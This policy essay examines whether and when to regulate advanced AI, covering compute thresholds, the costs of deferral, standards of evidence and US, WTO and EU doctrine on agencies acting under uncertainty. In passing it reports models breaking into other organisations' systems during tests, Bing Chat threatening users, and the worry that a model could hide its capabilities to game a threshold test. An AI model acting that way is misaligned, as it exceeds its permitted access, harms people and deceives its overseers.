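President Biden's executive order of October 30, 2023 required developers to report to the federal government on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10²³. The order directed the Secretary of Commerce to define the technical conditions for reporting and update them regularly. The two thresholds applied only until the Secretary first defined those conditions.

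European negotiators agreed on a lower number, 10²⁵, that December. The EU's AI Act entered into force on August 1, 2024. Under the Act, a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which gives its developer extra safety duties.

President Trump revoked Biden's order on January 20, 2025, but by then others had adopted its 10²⁶ threshold. California's legislature had used it in a 2024 safety bill, SB 1047, and the US Commerce Department had put it in an export rule published days before Trump took office. The department announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024, partly because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and he thought smaller ones might prove just as dangerous. A year later, he signed SB 53, which uses the same threshold.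 New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, and a South Korean decree that took effect in January 2026 also use it.

A shared number lets a company count its operations once for several governments. But it can look like a finding that several legislatures reached independently, when it comes from a figure that the White House chose as a temporary measure.

### What the thresholds measure

Lawmakers used training computation as a proxy for capability because models trained with more of it have generally been more capable, and because a developer can estimate the amount before training starts. In 2023 both thresholds were close to the amount used to train the most advanced models. The research group Epoch AI estimated that training OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, so the European threshold covered it, while the American one was meant for its successors.

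The substitute works less well when developers learn to train more efficiently. A common rule of thumb puts training computation at six operations for each active parameter (an adjustable number that the model uses to process a given piece of text) and each token, or fragment of text, in the training data. The Chinese company DeepSeek reported 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion tokens for its V3 model of December 2024. That gives

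6 × (37 × 10⁹) × (14.8 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.3 × 10²⁴,

about a third of the European threshold. Meta reported 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations for the largest version of its Llama 3.1, more than ten times as many. Yet V3 did better than Llama on most of the benchmarks in DeepSeek's report. At that point the European threshold caught the weaker model and missed the stronger one.

Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that the computation needed to reach a given level of performance in language models had been halving about every eight months. If that continued for three years, a developer could match a model trained with 10²⁵ operations by using about 4.4 × 10²³. A threshold meant to mark a fixed level of danger would therefore have to fall over time. But the AI Act defines high-impact capabilities by comparison with the most advanced models, which use more computation every year, so a threshold meant to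 mark the frontier would have to rise. By mid-2025 Epoch AI had counted more than 30 models above 10²⁵, too many for all of them to be at the frontier. Before lawmakers correct the threshold, they must decide whether it should mark a fixed level of danger or the frontier.

### Who can change the number

The laws differ a good deal in how they allow for such corrections.

| Measure | Threshold | Who can change it |
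|---|---|---|
| US executive order (2023, revoked 2025) | 10²⁶ | The Secretary of Commerce |
| EU AI Act (2024) | 10²⁵ | The European Commission, unless Parliament or the Council objects |
| California SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | 10²⁶ and a training cost above $100 million | A state agency could have changed the computation figure from 2027 |
| California SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | The legislature, with yearly advice from a state department |

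The European Commission can change the threshold through a "delegated act", a measure that supplements or amends parts of an EU law without a full new legislative process. Parliament and the Council, which represents the national governments, have three months to object and can extend that period by another three. The Commission can also designate an individual model below the threshold as high-impact, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The threshold is thus a default that regulators rely on until evidence about a particular model displaces it.

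California's SB 53 includes a training-compute threshold in its definition of a frontier model, so a model trained with less computation falls outside the law however capable it is. From 2027 the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update the definition, but only the legislature can change it. An earlier bill, SB 1047, would have let a state agency change the threshold.

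### What a settled rule is good for

Even an inaccurate threshold can be useful. A developer who knows the number can tell before spending anything on training whether the law will apply, and can hire safety staff in time. Two companies that train equally large models also get the same treatment. A regulator who judged each model separately, as the Supreme Court's *Chenery* decision often allows US agencies to do, could be more accurate but would have more opportunity to favour one company over another.

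A first rule can also make a stricter one easier to adopt. Wansley proposes that agencies announce the next limit when they adopt the current one. Suppose a rule allows 10 units of a pollutant and brings benefits of $200 million. The agency also announces a limit of 5 units, which would bring benefits of $300 million but currently costs more than that to meet. If a company later shows that its new technology can meet the stricter limit for less than $300 million, the agency must reconsider that limit and adopt it unless new information weighs against doing so. The company can then sell its technology to competitors that need it, so at least one member of the industry has a reason to support a rule that all of them might otherwise have opposed.

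Wansley expects limits set in this way to become stricter over time, since technology that reduces risk rarely gets more expensive. The scheme suits pollution because the agency limits the substance that does the harm. With AI, lowering a computation threshold from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ operations would cover more models without making computation a better indicator of which ones are dangerous.

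## What deferral costs, and how much evidence AI rules need

Binding rules are hard to change, so a regulator has a reason to wait before adopting one. But people can suffer harm in the meantime, as when some American workers died because a stricter limit on benzene came years late. The worked example gave a figure for that kind of harm. Deferral has other drawbacks that are harder to quantify, and some grow the longer it lasts.

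### Technology that outgrows control

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what people now call Collingridge's dilemma. While a technology is new, a government could easily change its course but knows too little about its effects to justify doing so. By the time the effects are clear, people and businesses depend on the technology, and changing it is slow and expensive. A regulator who waits to avoid locking in a bad rule may therefore let a harmful technology become entrenched. Collingridge recommended choices that are easy to correct if they turn out to be wrong, because he did not expect better forecasts to solve the problem.

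American politicians of both parties call their handling of social media a mistake. "We made this mistake with social media companies," Utah's governor, Spencer Cox, said in an interview for Semafor's *Politicians couldn’t keep kids off social media. They’ll try again with AI*. Several of them now want limits on children's use of AI before it becomes as common as online video. Researchers still disagree about how technology affects children, so social media is better evidence of how hard it is to regulate a popular product than of how much harm the delay caused.

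An AI developer can make a model impossible to withdraw in a day by publishing its weights, the numbers it learned in training. Anyone with the weights and enough computing power can run the model, and Just Security points out that nobody can withdraw it after publication. A developer that keeps the weights and sells access over the internet can still switch the model off for everyone. A regulator who waits for more evidence therefore takes a much bigger risk with published weights.

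### Evidence that nobody has to produce

Waiting helps only if someone collects the evidence and shares it, and AI companies often have little reason to do so. In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) give the example of Bing Chat, a Microsoft web assistant that sometimes threatened its users in 2023. Microsoft fixed the faults but never published a report on what caused them, although other researchers could have learned from one.

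Companies may also avoid recording problems. Casper and colleagues quote a legal guide that warns about engineers who email their supervisors about a possible design flaw, because the email may help the other side in court. A company that follows such advice has fewer records to give regulators if they eventually ask.

Outsiders can fill only part of the gap. In *AI Systems Are Getting More Powerful*, Taylor (2026) observes that AI's abilities are growing rapidly while the capacity to check them is not. Taylor set up the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government office that tests advanced models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes independent auditors with secure access to information that developers do not publish.

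### Piecemeal answers and improvised ones

If a national government leaves a question open, others will answer it. US state legislators introduced over 1,000 AI bills in 2025, and about 11% became law, according to The Stanford Review's *The Balkanization of American AI Policy*. States can learn from one another's attempts, but CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* finds that they disagree about key definitions and about what the laws should cover. Colorado Politics' *Trump AI framework puts ball in Congress’s court* (2026) predicts that federal agencies and foreign governments will also take their own approaches if Congress does nothing. Courts also answer these questions, but one lawsuit at a time and usually after someone has been hurt.

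Companies then have a reason to fight over who gets to decide. Stan (2026) reports in *AI lobbying is not about the rules. It is about the venue* that OpenAI's top strategist calls state-by-state regulation "reverse federalism", and that OpenAI's president helps fund a political group that wants federal law to override the states.

The executive branch can also act without any rule, and companies find this especially hard to plan for. In spring 2026 the White House refused to let Anthropic give more organisations access to Mythos, its model with exceptional hacking skills. Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* notes that the White House had no specific authority to block a model and no concrete thresholds for when to do so. In June the Commerce Department placed two newer models, Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, under an export control that barred foreign nationals from using them.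 *Two Drinks with. . . The Trump Adviser Headed to OpenAI* (Page, 2026) recounts that Anthropic responded by disabling both models for all its customers.

The adviser in that title is Dean Ball, who had worked on AI policy in the White House in 2025. In *What Should Be Done*, a Hyperdimensional essay from the same month, Ball complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a developer had to do to get a model approved. Developers earn back a large part of a model's cost in its first few months on sale, so every week of delay is expensive. Ball was about to join OpenAI, which stood to gain from clearer rules, but people outside the industry made similar complaints. *Locked Down*, by the policy writer Anton Leicht, reports that the administration later refused to publish its framework for access to the most advanced models.

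### Will the evidence come in time?

In 2024 Ball had made one of the clearest arguments for deferral. Hyperdimensional's *The Timing of AI Regulation* dates from when California was considering SB 1047. Ball argued that legislators should wait until the potential for catastrophe was clearer. They could then write a better bill, and the evidence would probably move the federal government to act, which he preferred to a state law. Anyone who thought this would be too late, he wrote, had to believe three things at once:

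- AI models will go from almost harmless to catastrophically dangerous in one leap.
- The dangerous models will be out of control, for instance because a developer publishes the weights or guards its model badly.
- Policymakers will remain indifferent while this happens, probably over 6 to 18 months.

Ball found the first of these the most believable. He doubted the second because the leading companies kept their weights private and could watch for misuse. He did not believe the third at all, since American governments had taken radical control of daily life within weeks of the pandemic's start.

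The argument has two weaknesses. First, an unlikely outcome may still be too likely to justify waiting. If each of the three beliefs independently has a one in ten chance of being true, the chance that all are true is one in 1,000. In the version of the worked example with a loss of one million, ruling now was the better choice at any probability above 3.5 in 100,000, which is almost thirty times lower. Second, the beliefs are not independent, because a sudden leap in capability would leave governments less time to react.

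The other weakness is that Ball's opponents need only believe that policymakers will act late or badly, not that they will be indifferent. Ball could reply that an early law may be bad too. He told 80,000 Hours that his big concern about AI governance was locking in "some suboptimal dynamic" and so bringing about the world that people were trying to avoid.

### What happened in 2026

The warning signs have since appeared. Anthropic judged its Mythos model too dangerous for general release. Then, over the summer, it emerged that models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had broken into other organisations' systems during tests.

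Much of Ball's forecast has proved right. The danger emerged gradually. In *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, Ball says Mythos is roughly what one would expect from a model of its size and notes that people had predicted such hacking skills for years. Anthropic also kept the model under control by limiting access to it, and the government took the danger seriously.

But Mythos is one case, and its developer was known for caution. Another company might have released it. Ball also argued that companies that keep their weights private can catch customers who misuse a model. He had not discussed the kind of lost control seen in the break-ins, where the models did the damage while their own developers were testing them.

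The forecast was least accurate about what the government would do with the evidence. Ball had hoped for a better-grounded, more precise bill. The evidence came in time to legislate, but by December 2026 Congress had still not enacted a law on the safety of the most advanced models, and the White House had improvised. In *Aviate, Navigate, Communicate* (Hyperdimensional, May 2026), Ball called the result a licensing regime with no basis in law or technical reality. He judged it worse than the direction of policy under President Biden, and much worse than the disclosure laws in California and New York.

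It isn't clear that passing SB 1047 in 2024 would have prevented this. A California statute could not have determined when the US Commerce Department restricts a model, but a federal law might have, even one that only specified who could restrict a model and on what grounds. Ball treats waiting as a choice between a law now and a better law later. In 2026 the US had neither, and officials used whatever powers they had.

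Ball has changed his mind about some things. He supported SB 53, California's narrower bill of 2025, after a new generation of models impressed him. After Mythos, he wrote that laissez-faire was unlikely to work, though he still rejected licensing by a government agency. In September 2026, Exame's *'É hora de encerrar a corrida da IA', diz executivo da OpenAI* (2026) reported his view that human experts were no longer able to guarantee that the most advanced systems would behave safely, or soon wouldn't be. He called for governments to cooperate instead of racing. By October he was OpenAI's head of strategic futures, according to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026).

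He has not withdrawn the argument about timing. The "mea culpa" in his June essay is for failing to counter colleagues in the administration who played down the risks. In Hyperdimensional's *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part II)*, from February 2026, he still opposed binding safety standards "at this time" because he doubted officials could design good ones. His doubt remained after Mythos, and in June he wrote that a standard published the next day might be irrelevant by September.

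### Rules aimed at the wrong thing

Ball's 2024 case for waiting depends on when evidence of danger arrives. In *A Moving Target*, Leicht argued instead that legislators should wait because they don't yet know what to regulate. Leicht made this argument in July 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed ban on state AI laws.

Leicht's main example is the EU's AI Act. Its drafters first focused on particular uses of AI, then added duties based on training computation when general-purpose models became important. Developers then began improving results by letting models compute for longer while answering, which made training computation a poorer guide to what a model could do. Leicht admitted he could not give a strong answer if the US government asked what comprehensive law to pass. He did not know whether the law should regulate models, the products built on them, or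 the companies.

Leicht was also unsure that waiting would help. A large computing centre is useful for almost any kind of AI, so building one reveals little about what developers will do next. Effects on jobs and growth are more informative but may show up too late. He also doubted laws that take effect only when AI passes some measurable point. Companies would have to guess when a loosely worded condition applied, and they would be tempted to manipulate the test for a precise one, perhaps by having a model hide what it can do. Politicians also get little credit for a law that has no effect for years.

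His argument therefore supports deferring comprehensive rules, but it gives little reason to expect that the answer will become obvious. Some things did become clearer over the following year. By June 2026 Ball thought that regulators should focus on the company rather than on individual models. Developers produce many models and may soon update them continuously, and some of the risk comes from models that a company uses only internally. If he is right, a detailed 2025 law about models would have had the wrong target, so waiting had some value.

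Dickinson and Frazier (2025), in *How Not to Embarrass the Future*, go further, arguing that lawmakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. Statutes are hard to change once passed, they say, and a rule in one large market can spread to others. California's flammability rule for furniture effectively became a national standard. Manufacturers met it with flame retardants that may be toxic, and people understood the health risks only later. If legislators insist on acting, Dickinson and Frazier want AI statutes to expire unless renewed, take effect only once an agency can enforce them, and include a review of whether they worked. But they doubt that politicians will be patient enough to pass such laws, and would rely mainly on judges applying existing law on negligence, defective products and defamation.

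The furniture rule shows that a hasty rule can do lasting damage, but showing that haste is the more common mistake would require a comparison with rules that came too late. Dickinson and Frazier prefer to rely on courts, which works best when a harm is limited, an injured person can identify who caused it, and the defendant can pay. It works much less well for a catastrophe, where compensation would come too late and might exceed what any company owns. They accept that new, systemic risks may need targeted and temporary statutes.

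They also count it as an advantage that lawsuits bring facts to light, and courts can indeed force companies to hand over documents. But fear of those same lawsuits is why the legal guide quoted by Casper and colleagues warns engineers about their emails. Courts are likely to learn more if another law requires companies to keep records.

### How much proof to ask for

In a 2024 article that Casper and colleagues quote, Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors argued that if policymakers want "highly committal policy", the risks it addresses "should meet a high evidentiary standard". They did not ask for strong proof before every measure. Their position fits the reasoning about option value, but the harm may be irreversible too, and a fixed standard of proof ignores how much worse one mistake, regulating needlessly or waiting too long, might be than the other.

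Casper and colleagues object that the article's goals, such as listing the ways AI could do harm and the possible policies, are too vague for anyone to tell when researchers have met them. Others could then claim the goals are unmet as an excuse for further delay.

In July 2025 the same seventeen researchers and three more published a fuller proposal that addresses much of this. They want policy to help produce evidence faster as well as follow it. Governments would encourage testing before release, require major developers to disclose more about their safety practices, monitor harms after release, and protect outside researchers who test models in good faith. Researchers who study how to get around a model's safeguards can currently lose access to it or face legal action. The twenty researchers also suggest agreeing in advance how to respond to particular evidence, so that people who disagree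 about when a danger will appear can still agree on what to do if it does.

They put particular weight on "marginal risk", the danger AI adds beyond what people can already do with tools such as search engines. The comparison is useful, but it requires good data, and for many risks the developers have the best data.

Casper and colleagues think that a high standard of proof does the most harm where evidence is biased. Some effects of AI are easier to measure than others. Testers can count openly hostile statements about a group more easily than they can detect subtler prejudice in a model's associations. A catastrophe that has never happened leaves no record. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and engineers neglected safety warnings partly because of that record.

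They propose different standards for two kinds of rule. They argue that a lack of scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to delay "substantive" regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI. But they see it as a reason to adopt "process" regulation, which governs how developers do their work, for example by requiring risk assessments, because these rules help to improve that understanding.

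Their paper lists 15 goals of this sort. Developers would have to register advanced models, assess their risks, let outsiders assess them too, and report incidents. They would also document their security, their computing resources and any procedure for shutting a model down. Other goals include public AI institutes, labels on AI-generated content and protection for whistleblowers. When Casper and colleagues compared seven jurisdictions in February 2025, the EU fully met nine goals. Britain and the United States met one each, by having an AI institute.

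Casper and colleagues think the drawbacks of process rules are small. They say that if a computation threshold for registering models is too low, some companies will do unnecessary paperwork. But a threshold can also miss capable models, as the European one missed DeepSeek's V3. At least one of the 15 goals is also not purely about evidence, because it would let courts compare a developer's safety records with those of its peers. A company that did less than its rivals might then lose a lawsuit, so common practice could become a minimum standard that no legislature had adopted.

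### What tobacco can show

Casper and colleagues also argue that industries have misused calls for evidence before. Tobacco companies, and later the fossil fuel industry, promoted doubtful science and insisted that nobody knew enough to act. S. J. Green, a head of research at British American Tobacco, helped organise the company's campaign but later broke with it and called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". To show the resemblance, Casper and colleagues place a 1965 statement about tobacco and a 1990 statement about the climate beside a 2024 letter against SB 1047, and ask readers to guess which is which.

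The three are hard to tell apart, but this does not show that the letter was insincere. People who want to delay a rule no matter what will ask for more evidence, and so will people who honestly doubt that the rule is needed. If both groups are about equally likely to ask, we can learn almost nothing from the request about which group someone belongs to. The paper's historical examples also include only cases in which the danger proved real. More evidence before California adopted its furniture rule might have prevented harm. Casper and colleagues themselves warn against treating everyone who calls for evidence as one camp.

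More specifically, they complain that the 2024 article did not disclose that five of its seventeen authors had ties to companies that AI rules might affect, including Meta and Databricks. This was a failing, since readers might have judged the argument differently had they known. The ties show that some authors had an interest in the outcome, but not that they disbelieved what they wrote. The 2025 proposal lists several such ties.

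People's conduct is a better guide than their wording to whether they sincerely want more evidence. Those who do should support measures that would produce it and change their position when it arrives. Bommasani's group supports such measures, and Ball has done some of both. By Ball's account, some administration officials and their allies did neither in 2025. A draft executive order called the catastrophic potential of AI a "purely speculative suspicion", and the same people regarded state disclosure laws as a bigger threat than the catastrophes. They may have meant what they said, but they opposed laws that could have tested it.

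The historical comparison supports a more modest conclusion, that companies profiting from delay can influence both the evidence and the standard of proof, whatever their motives. A legislature should therefore not let them decide when there is enough evidence.

### What both sides accept

Most people in this dispute support some duties that would produce evidence. Soon after the veto of SB 1047, Ball said on the Lawfare podcast that transparency about safety plans was a good idea for the industry. Leicht supported reporting requirements, whistleblower protection and outside testing, although he thought comprehensive rules were premature. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, looks for measures that cost little or bring clear benefits even if the feared risks never appear, and its list begins with transparency.

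Dickinson and Frazier are more doubtful, warning that disclosure produces only paperwork if the government cannot evaluate what it receives. A US environmental impact statement may cost $250,000 to $2 million, and little information exists on whether such studies are worth it. The warning applies to AI because in 2026 CAISI had a budget of less than $10 million, and the White House dismissed its new director within days of his appointment. This is a good reason to fund expert staff before a reporting duty begins, but only a weak argument against the duty itself, because those staff would need information to examine.

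Many of them also dislike unlimited official discretion. The Cato Institute's *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* argues for narrow legislation, and for making any power to shut down a model depend on a clear definition of catastrophic risk and a judge's approval. Deferral provides neither of these safeguards.

The main remaining disagreement is over who decides what is safe enough. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* compares several plans for private auditors to inspect AI developers. Anthropic's proposal and a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have CAISI set the safety outcomes that developers must achieve, while OpenAI would have CAISI set only the audit methods. Fathom, an advocacy group Ball is affiliated with, prefers that CAISI set the outcomes.

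If the government sets only the methods, an auditor can confirm that a company followed its own safety plan, but nobody outside the company has decided whether the plan is good enough. Ball accepts this as a fair criticism of his own similar proposal, but answers that nobody yet knows how to write an excellent safety standard and that the leading developers are best placed to write a good one. He may be right about the technical parts, but writing a standard also means deciding how much risk the public should bear, and AI developers have no special expertise in that.

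## What the law requires of a regulator that rules or waits

The law limits a regulator's choice between ruling and waiting, even when one option looks like it costs less. In the United States, people and companies harmed by an agency's decision can often ask a court to review it. Courts let agencies act on incomplete evidence or wait for more, but they usually expect an explanation that fits the statute. The leading cases concern company stock, disability benefits, nuclear waste, seatbelts and greenhouse gases.

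### Deciding one case at a time

An agency that doubts it knows enough for a general rule can often decide individual cases instead. The main authority is *SEC v. Chenery* (1947), which arose from the reorganisation of a utility holding company. The company's managers bought its preferred stock while the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) was considering their plans. Under one plan, that stock would have been converted into more than 10% of the new company's common stock. Nobody accused the managers of fraud and no rule forbade the purchases, but the SEC refused to let them profit. It approved only a plan under which they gave up the stock for what they had paid plus dividends.

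The Supreme Court rejected the SEC's order in 1943 because the agency had relied on court precedents that did not support it. The SEC reached the same result again, this time citing its own experience of reorganisations, and in 1947 the Court upheld it. The Court wanted agencies to make policy through general rules as far as possible, but it gave three reasons why an agency might have no rule to apply:

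- The agency could not reasonably have foreseen the problem.
- It has too little experience to turn a tentative judgement into a "hard and fast rule".
- The problem is too specialised and varied for a general rule to cover.

The point about experience comes closest to giving an agency a right to wait for the facts, but it only lets the agency postpone the general rule. The SEC still had to approve or reject the plan in front of it, and the managers learned what the standard was only after they had bought the stock. The Court accepted this, reasoning that every first decision on a new question applies to past conduct, and that an agency must weigh the unfairness of this against the harm of allowing the conduct.

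Lawson and Postell (2023), in *Against the Chenery II "Doctrine"*, argue that lawyers have read far too much into *Chenery II*, an opinion that only four justices signed. They say Congress has no power to take someone's property by inventing a new standard in that person's case, so it cannot give an agency that power. They want courts to presume that agencies lack it. Their argument covers only decisions that deprive someone of life, liberty or property, and they concede that it would have almost no chance if a litigant put it directly to a court today.

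Deacon (2024), in *Chenery II Revisited*, would keep the doctrine. An agency has to give reasons and treat like cases alike, so it can't avoid making policy when it decides a new kind of case. To protect the first company affected, Deacon would instead require the agency to consider milder options, such as waiving the fine or applying the policy only in future, and to justify its choice. This approach seems better suited to a technology that keeps surprising people. On Lawson and Postell's view, an agency that met an unforeseen danger might have to write a rule before it could act, unless the statute already covered the danger.

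### Settling a fact for every case

An agency that does know enough about a general fact can settle it once, by rule. The Supreme Court's *Heckler, Secretary of Health and Human Services v. Campbell* (1983) concerned Carmen Campbell, a hotel maid with a bad back who had applied for disability benefits. She qualified only if she could do no other substantial work that existed in the national economy. Until 1978 the government relied on vocational experts to testify about suitable jobs, and critics complained that the experts treated similar people differently. The government then published a grid that showed whether enough jobs existed for each combination of physical ability, age, education and work experience. The judge at Campbell's hearing found that she could do light work, consulted the grid and denied her claim.

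The Supreme Court upheld the grid. Campbell was entitled to a hearing on her abilities because they were specific to her. The jobs available in the economy were a general fact, in Davis's sense, so the government did not have to prove it again at each of more than 250,000 hearings a year. The regulations also barred judges from applying the grid to anyone it described inaccurately.

Campbell later applied again, and officials found her disabled, partly because of emotional problems the first judge had never explored. The grid may well have been right about the economy, but the judge had applied it to an incomplete description of Campbell.

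Three weeks after that ruling, the Court let another agency decide a much less certain question of fact. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had to consider environmental effects before it licensed a power plant. It told its licensing boards to assume that the most dangerous waste would release nothing once the government had sealed it in a permanent repository, although no such repository existed. The NRC admitted that water might get in after a geological fault, a meteor strike or human digging, and it called the evidence that anyone would find a suitable site "tentative but favorable". Its staff accepted that nobody could rigorously verify risks over such long periods, so this is a good example of Weinberg's trans-scientific questions.

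The Supreme Court's *Baltimore Gas & Electric Company v. Natural Resources Defense Council Inc* (1983) upheld the assumption by eight votes to none. The boards used it for a limited purpose, while separate programmes dealt with how and where to bury the waste. It was also one optimistic figure in a table of otherwise cautious estimates. For instance, the table was based on all the radioactive gases in the spent fuel escaping before the repository closed. Finally, the NRC was making predictions at the frontiers of science, where the Court thought judges should defer most. The NRC had also published its doubts, which helped its case.

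Victor Gilinsky, an NRC commissioner, agreed that the figure would not change the outcome for any single plant, but thought the NRC should openly decide whether to license any reactors before anyone had solved the waste problem. A default assumption can prevent that decision, because each board takes the answer as given. The United States still has no permanent repository for this waste. In 2012 a federal appeals court threw out a related NRC finding, that a repository would be available when necessary, because the agency had not considered what would happen if the government never built one.

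### Uncertainty as an excuse

In 1977 the US Department of Transportation ordered carmakers to install airbags or seatbelts that fasten automatically. It estimated that these could prevent about 12,000 deaths a year and expected 60% of new cars to have airbags. By 1981 the manufacturers planned to use automatic belts in about 99% of cars, and owners could easily and permanently detach most of these belts. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) then repealed the requirement. Compliance would cost about $1 billion, and the agency said it could not reliably predict that belt use would rise by even five percentage points.

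In *Motor Vehicle Mfrs. Ass'n of U.S., Inc. v. State Farm* (1983), the Supreme Court accepted that serious doubt about whether a safety standard will work can justify repealing it or declining to issue it. But the Court did not accept the car industry's argument that "substantial uncertainty" is enough on its own to justify a repeal. The agency must also explain what the existing evidence shows and, generally, why it is repealing the rule before looking for more evidence.

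NHTSA had not done so. It still believed that airbags worked, yet it had never considered requiring them in every car, and all nine justices faulted it for that. Five also thought it had dismissed automatic belts too quickly. Surveys had found that people used them more than twice as often as manual ones. NHTSA was entitled to distrust the surveys, because the buyers were unusual and their cars would not start with the belt undone. However, it had overlooked the fact that an automatic belt keeps working until someone detaches it. Between 20% and 50% of motorists wore a belt at least sometimes, and automatic belts would probably protect them more often.

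The Court also held that an agency must explain a repeal more fully than a decision not to act in the first place. An agency that fears a mistake therefore has another reason not to adopt a rule. The car standard returned in 1984, after what a Justice Department brief describes as nearly 15 years of analysis, rulemaking and litigation.

### Refusing to decide

Courts sometimes review a regulator's refusal to act. In 1999 a group of organisations petitioned the EPA to limit greenhouse gases from new cars. The Clean Air Act requires the agency to regulate car emissions that, in its judgement, contribute to air pollution which "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger public health or welfare". The EPA refused in 2003. It said that it lacked the authority, and that a rule would be unwise anyway because voluntary programmes already existed, regulating might weaken the president's position in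 negotiations with developing countries, and the science was still uncertain.

In *Massachusetts v. EPA*, the Supreme Court (2007) ruled 5–4 against the agency. The majority wrote that judges should be highly deferential when an agency declines to make a rule, but that the agency's reasons must bear on the question in the statute. The EPA therefore could not rely on foreign negotiations, which the Court said had nothing to do with whether greenhouse gases are dangerous, or on "residual uncertainty". If the uncertainty was too profound for the agency to make a reasoned judgement, the agency had to say so.

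Justice Antonin Scalia objected in dissent that the Supreme Court's ruling left profound scientific uncertainty as the only permissible reason for delay. The majority's wording is a little wider because it also allows "some reasonable explanation" for not deciding, but the majority gave no example of another explanation that would be enough.

How much evidence an agency needs depends heavily on the statute. The Clean Air Act lets the agency act on harm it can reasonably anticipate, whereas the Supreme Court's 1980 benzene decision required OSHA to find a significant risk before it could tighten a workplace limit. Legislators writing an AI law can choose either kind of wording, and so decide in advance how long a regulator may or must wait.

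In 2009, ten years after the petition, the EPA concluded that greenhouse gases endanger the public. It repealed that finding in February 2026, relying mainly on a legal argument that the Clean Air Act does not authorise car standards aimed at global climate change, according to Mondaq's *Challenges To EPA's Repeal Of The 2009 Endangerment Finding*. Under *State Farm*, a repeal on scientific grounds would have required the agency to account for the evidence. The legal argument avoids much of that difficulty and would have a more lasting effect. Nilsen (2026), in *19 years ago, the Supreme Court told EPA it could regulate climate*, reports experts' view that only Congress could restore the EPA's authority if the argument succeeds.

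The EPA's rescission of its endangerment finding may well fail in court. The Volokh Conspiracy's *Will Courts Uphold the EPA's Rescission of the "Endangerment Finding"?* (2026) calls the agency's arguments weak, because *Loper Bright* left in place earlier interpretations such as the one in *Massachusetts*. The post is by a lawyer who once argued for the EPA's current reading in a brief. But all five justices in the 2007 *Massachusetts* majority have left the Court, while three of the four dissenters remain.

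### Taking too long

An agency may also neither refuse nor decide. Federal law lets courts compel action that an agency has "unreasonably delayed", and in *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC* (1984) the federal appeals court in Washington listed six considerations, known as the TRAC factors:

- A "rule of reason" governs how long an agency may take.
- Any timetable in the statute helps to define what is reasonable.
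- Delay is less tolerable when it threatens health than when it costs money.
- Hurrying one decision may hold up more important work.
- The court should consider whom the delay harms, and how badly.
- Delay can be unreasonable even if the agency acted in good faith.

These factors leave judges a lot of discretion, and an agency with too few staff and many duties can often justify years of delay. But courts sometimes order an agency to act. In 2009 the EPA agreed to consider tighter limits on lead in household dust. Eight years later it had not proposed any, and a federal appeals court ordered it to do so within 90 days. The Supreme Court held in 2004 that someone who sues over delay must identify a particular step that the law requires the agency to take, so a general complaint that an agency is neglecting a danger won't succeed.

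### Acting first and checking later

The World Trade Organization (WTO) deals with the opposite worry, that governments will use scientific doubt as a pretext for keeping out foreign goods. Its agreement on sanitary and phytosanitary (SPS) measures, which covers food safety and animal and plant health, normally requires a government to base such measures on a scientific risk assessment. When the evidence is insufficient, Article 5.7 allows a government to adopt a provisional measure based on the information available, but the government must seek the missing evidence and review the measure within a reasonable time.

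WTO judges have enforced these conditions. Japan required exporters to test their treatment against the codling moth, a pest, separately on each variety of a fruit. In 1999 the WTO's Appellate Body ruled that Japan had not looked for evidence that varieties differed in a relevant way. It also found that Japan had not reviewed the requirement in the four years since the agreement took effect, although the evidence would have been fairly easy to collect. In a 2003 case about apples, the Appellate Body added that evidence is insufficient when there is too little of it for an adequate risk assessment, which excludes doubts that remain after plenty of research.

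Uncertainty too deep for a reasoned judgement was the EPA's best excuse for doing nothing, but under Article 5.7 it allows a government to act.

The EU's precautionary principle also favours action, because it lets the authorities restrict a product before anyone has proved it harmful. The EU treaties make the principle a basis of environmental policy, and European courts apply it to health as well. In guidance from 2000, the European Commission said that precautionary measures should be proportionate, take account of costs and benefits, and remain open to review as the science develops. The authorities may also require the producer to supply the missing evidence.

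In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on virginiamycin, an antibiotic that farmers fed to animals to make them grow faster. Pfizer, the manufacturer, pointed out that the EU's scientific committee had found no immediate risk to public health. The court held that the authorities could depart from the committee's advice if they gave scientific reasons of comparable quality, but could not ban a product over a purely hypothetical risk.

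Sunstein has criticised strong versions of the precautionary principle as incoherent because regulation also creates risks, so a rule against all risky choices would forbid every option. The Commission's version mostly avoids this objection because it requires a comparison of costs and benefits. But it gives no formula for that comparison, so two careful officials could apply it to the same evidence and disagree.

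### Applying the tests to AI

None of these cases concerned AI, and what follows is the author's inference. Suppose that a legislature lets an agency require AI developers to pass a safety test before releasing a model. The tests would then raise roughly these questions:

| Source of the test | Question for the AI regulator |
|---|---|
| *Chenery* | If you are blocking one model without a general rule, why are you not ready to make one? |
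| *Heckler* | Is this fact the same for every model, and can a developer show that its own model differs? |
| *Baltimore Gas* | Have you published the doubts about your assumption and been cautious elsewhere to offset them? |
| *State Farm* | If you are dropping a test as unreliable, have you considered a better one? |
| *Massachusetts* | Does your reason for not deciding concern the danger named in the statute? |
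| TRAC factors | How long have you taken, did the law set a deadline, and are lives at risk? |
| SPS Article 5.7 | Are you collecting the missing evidence, and when will you review the rule? |
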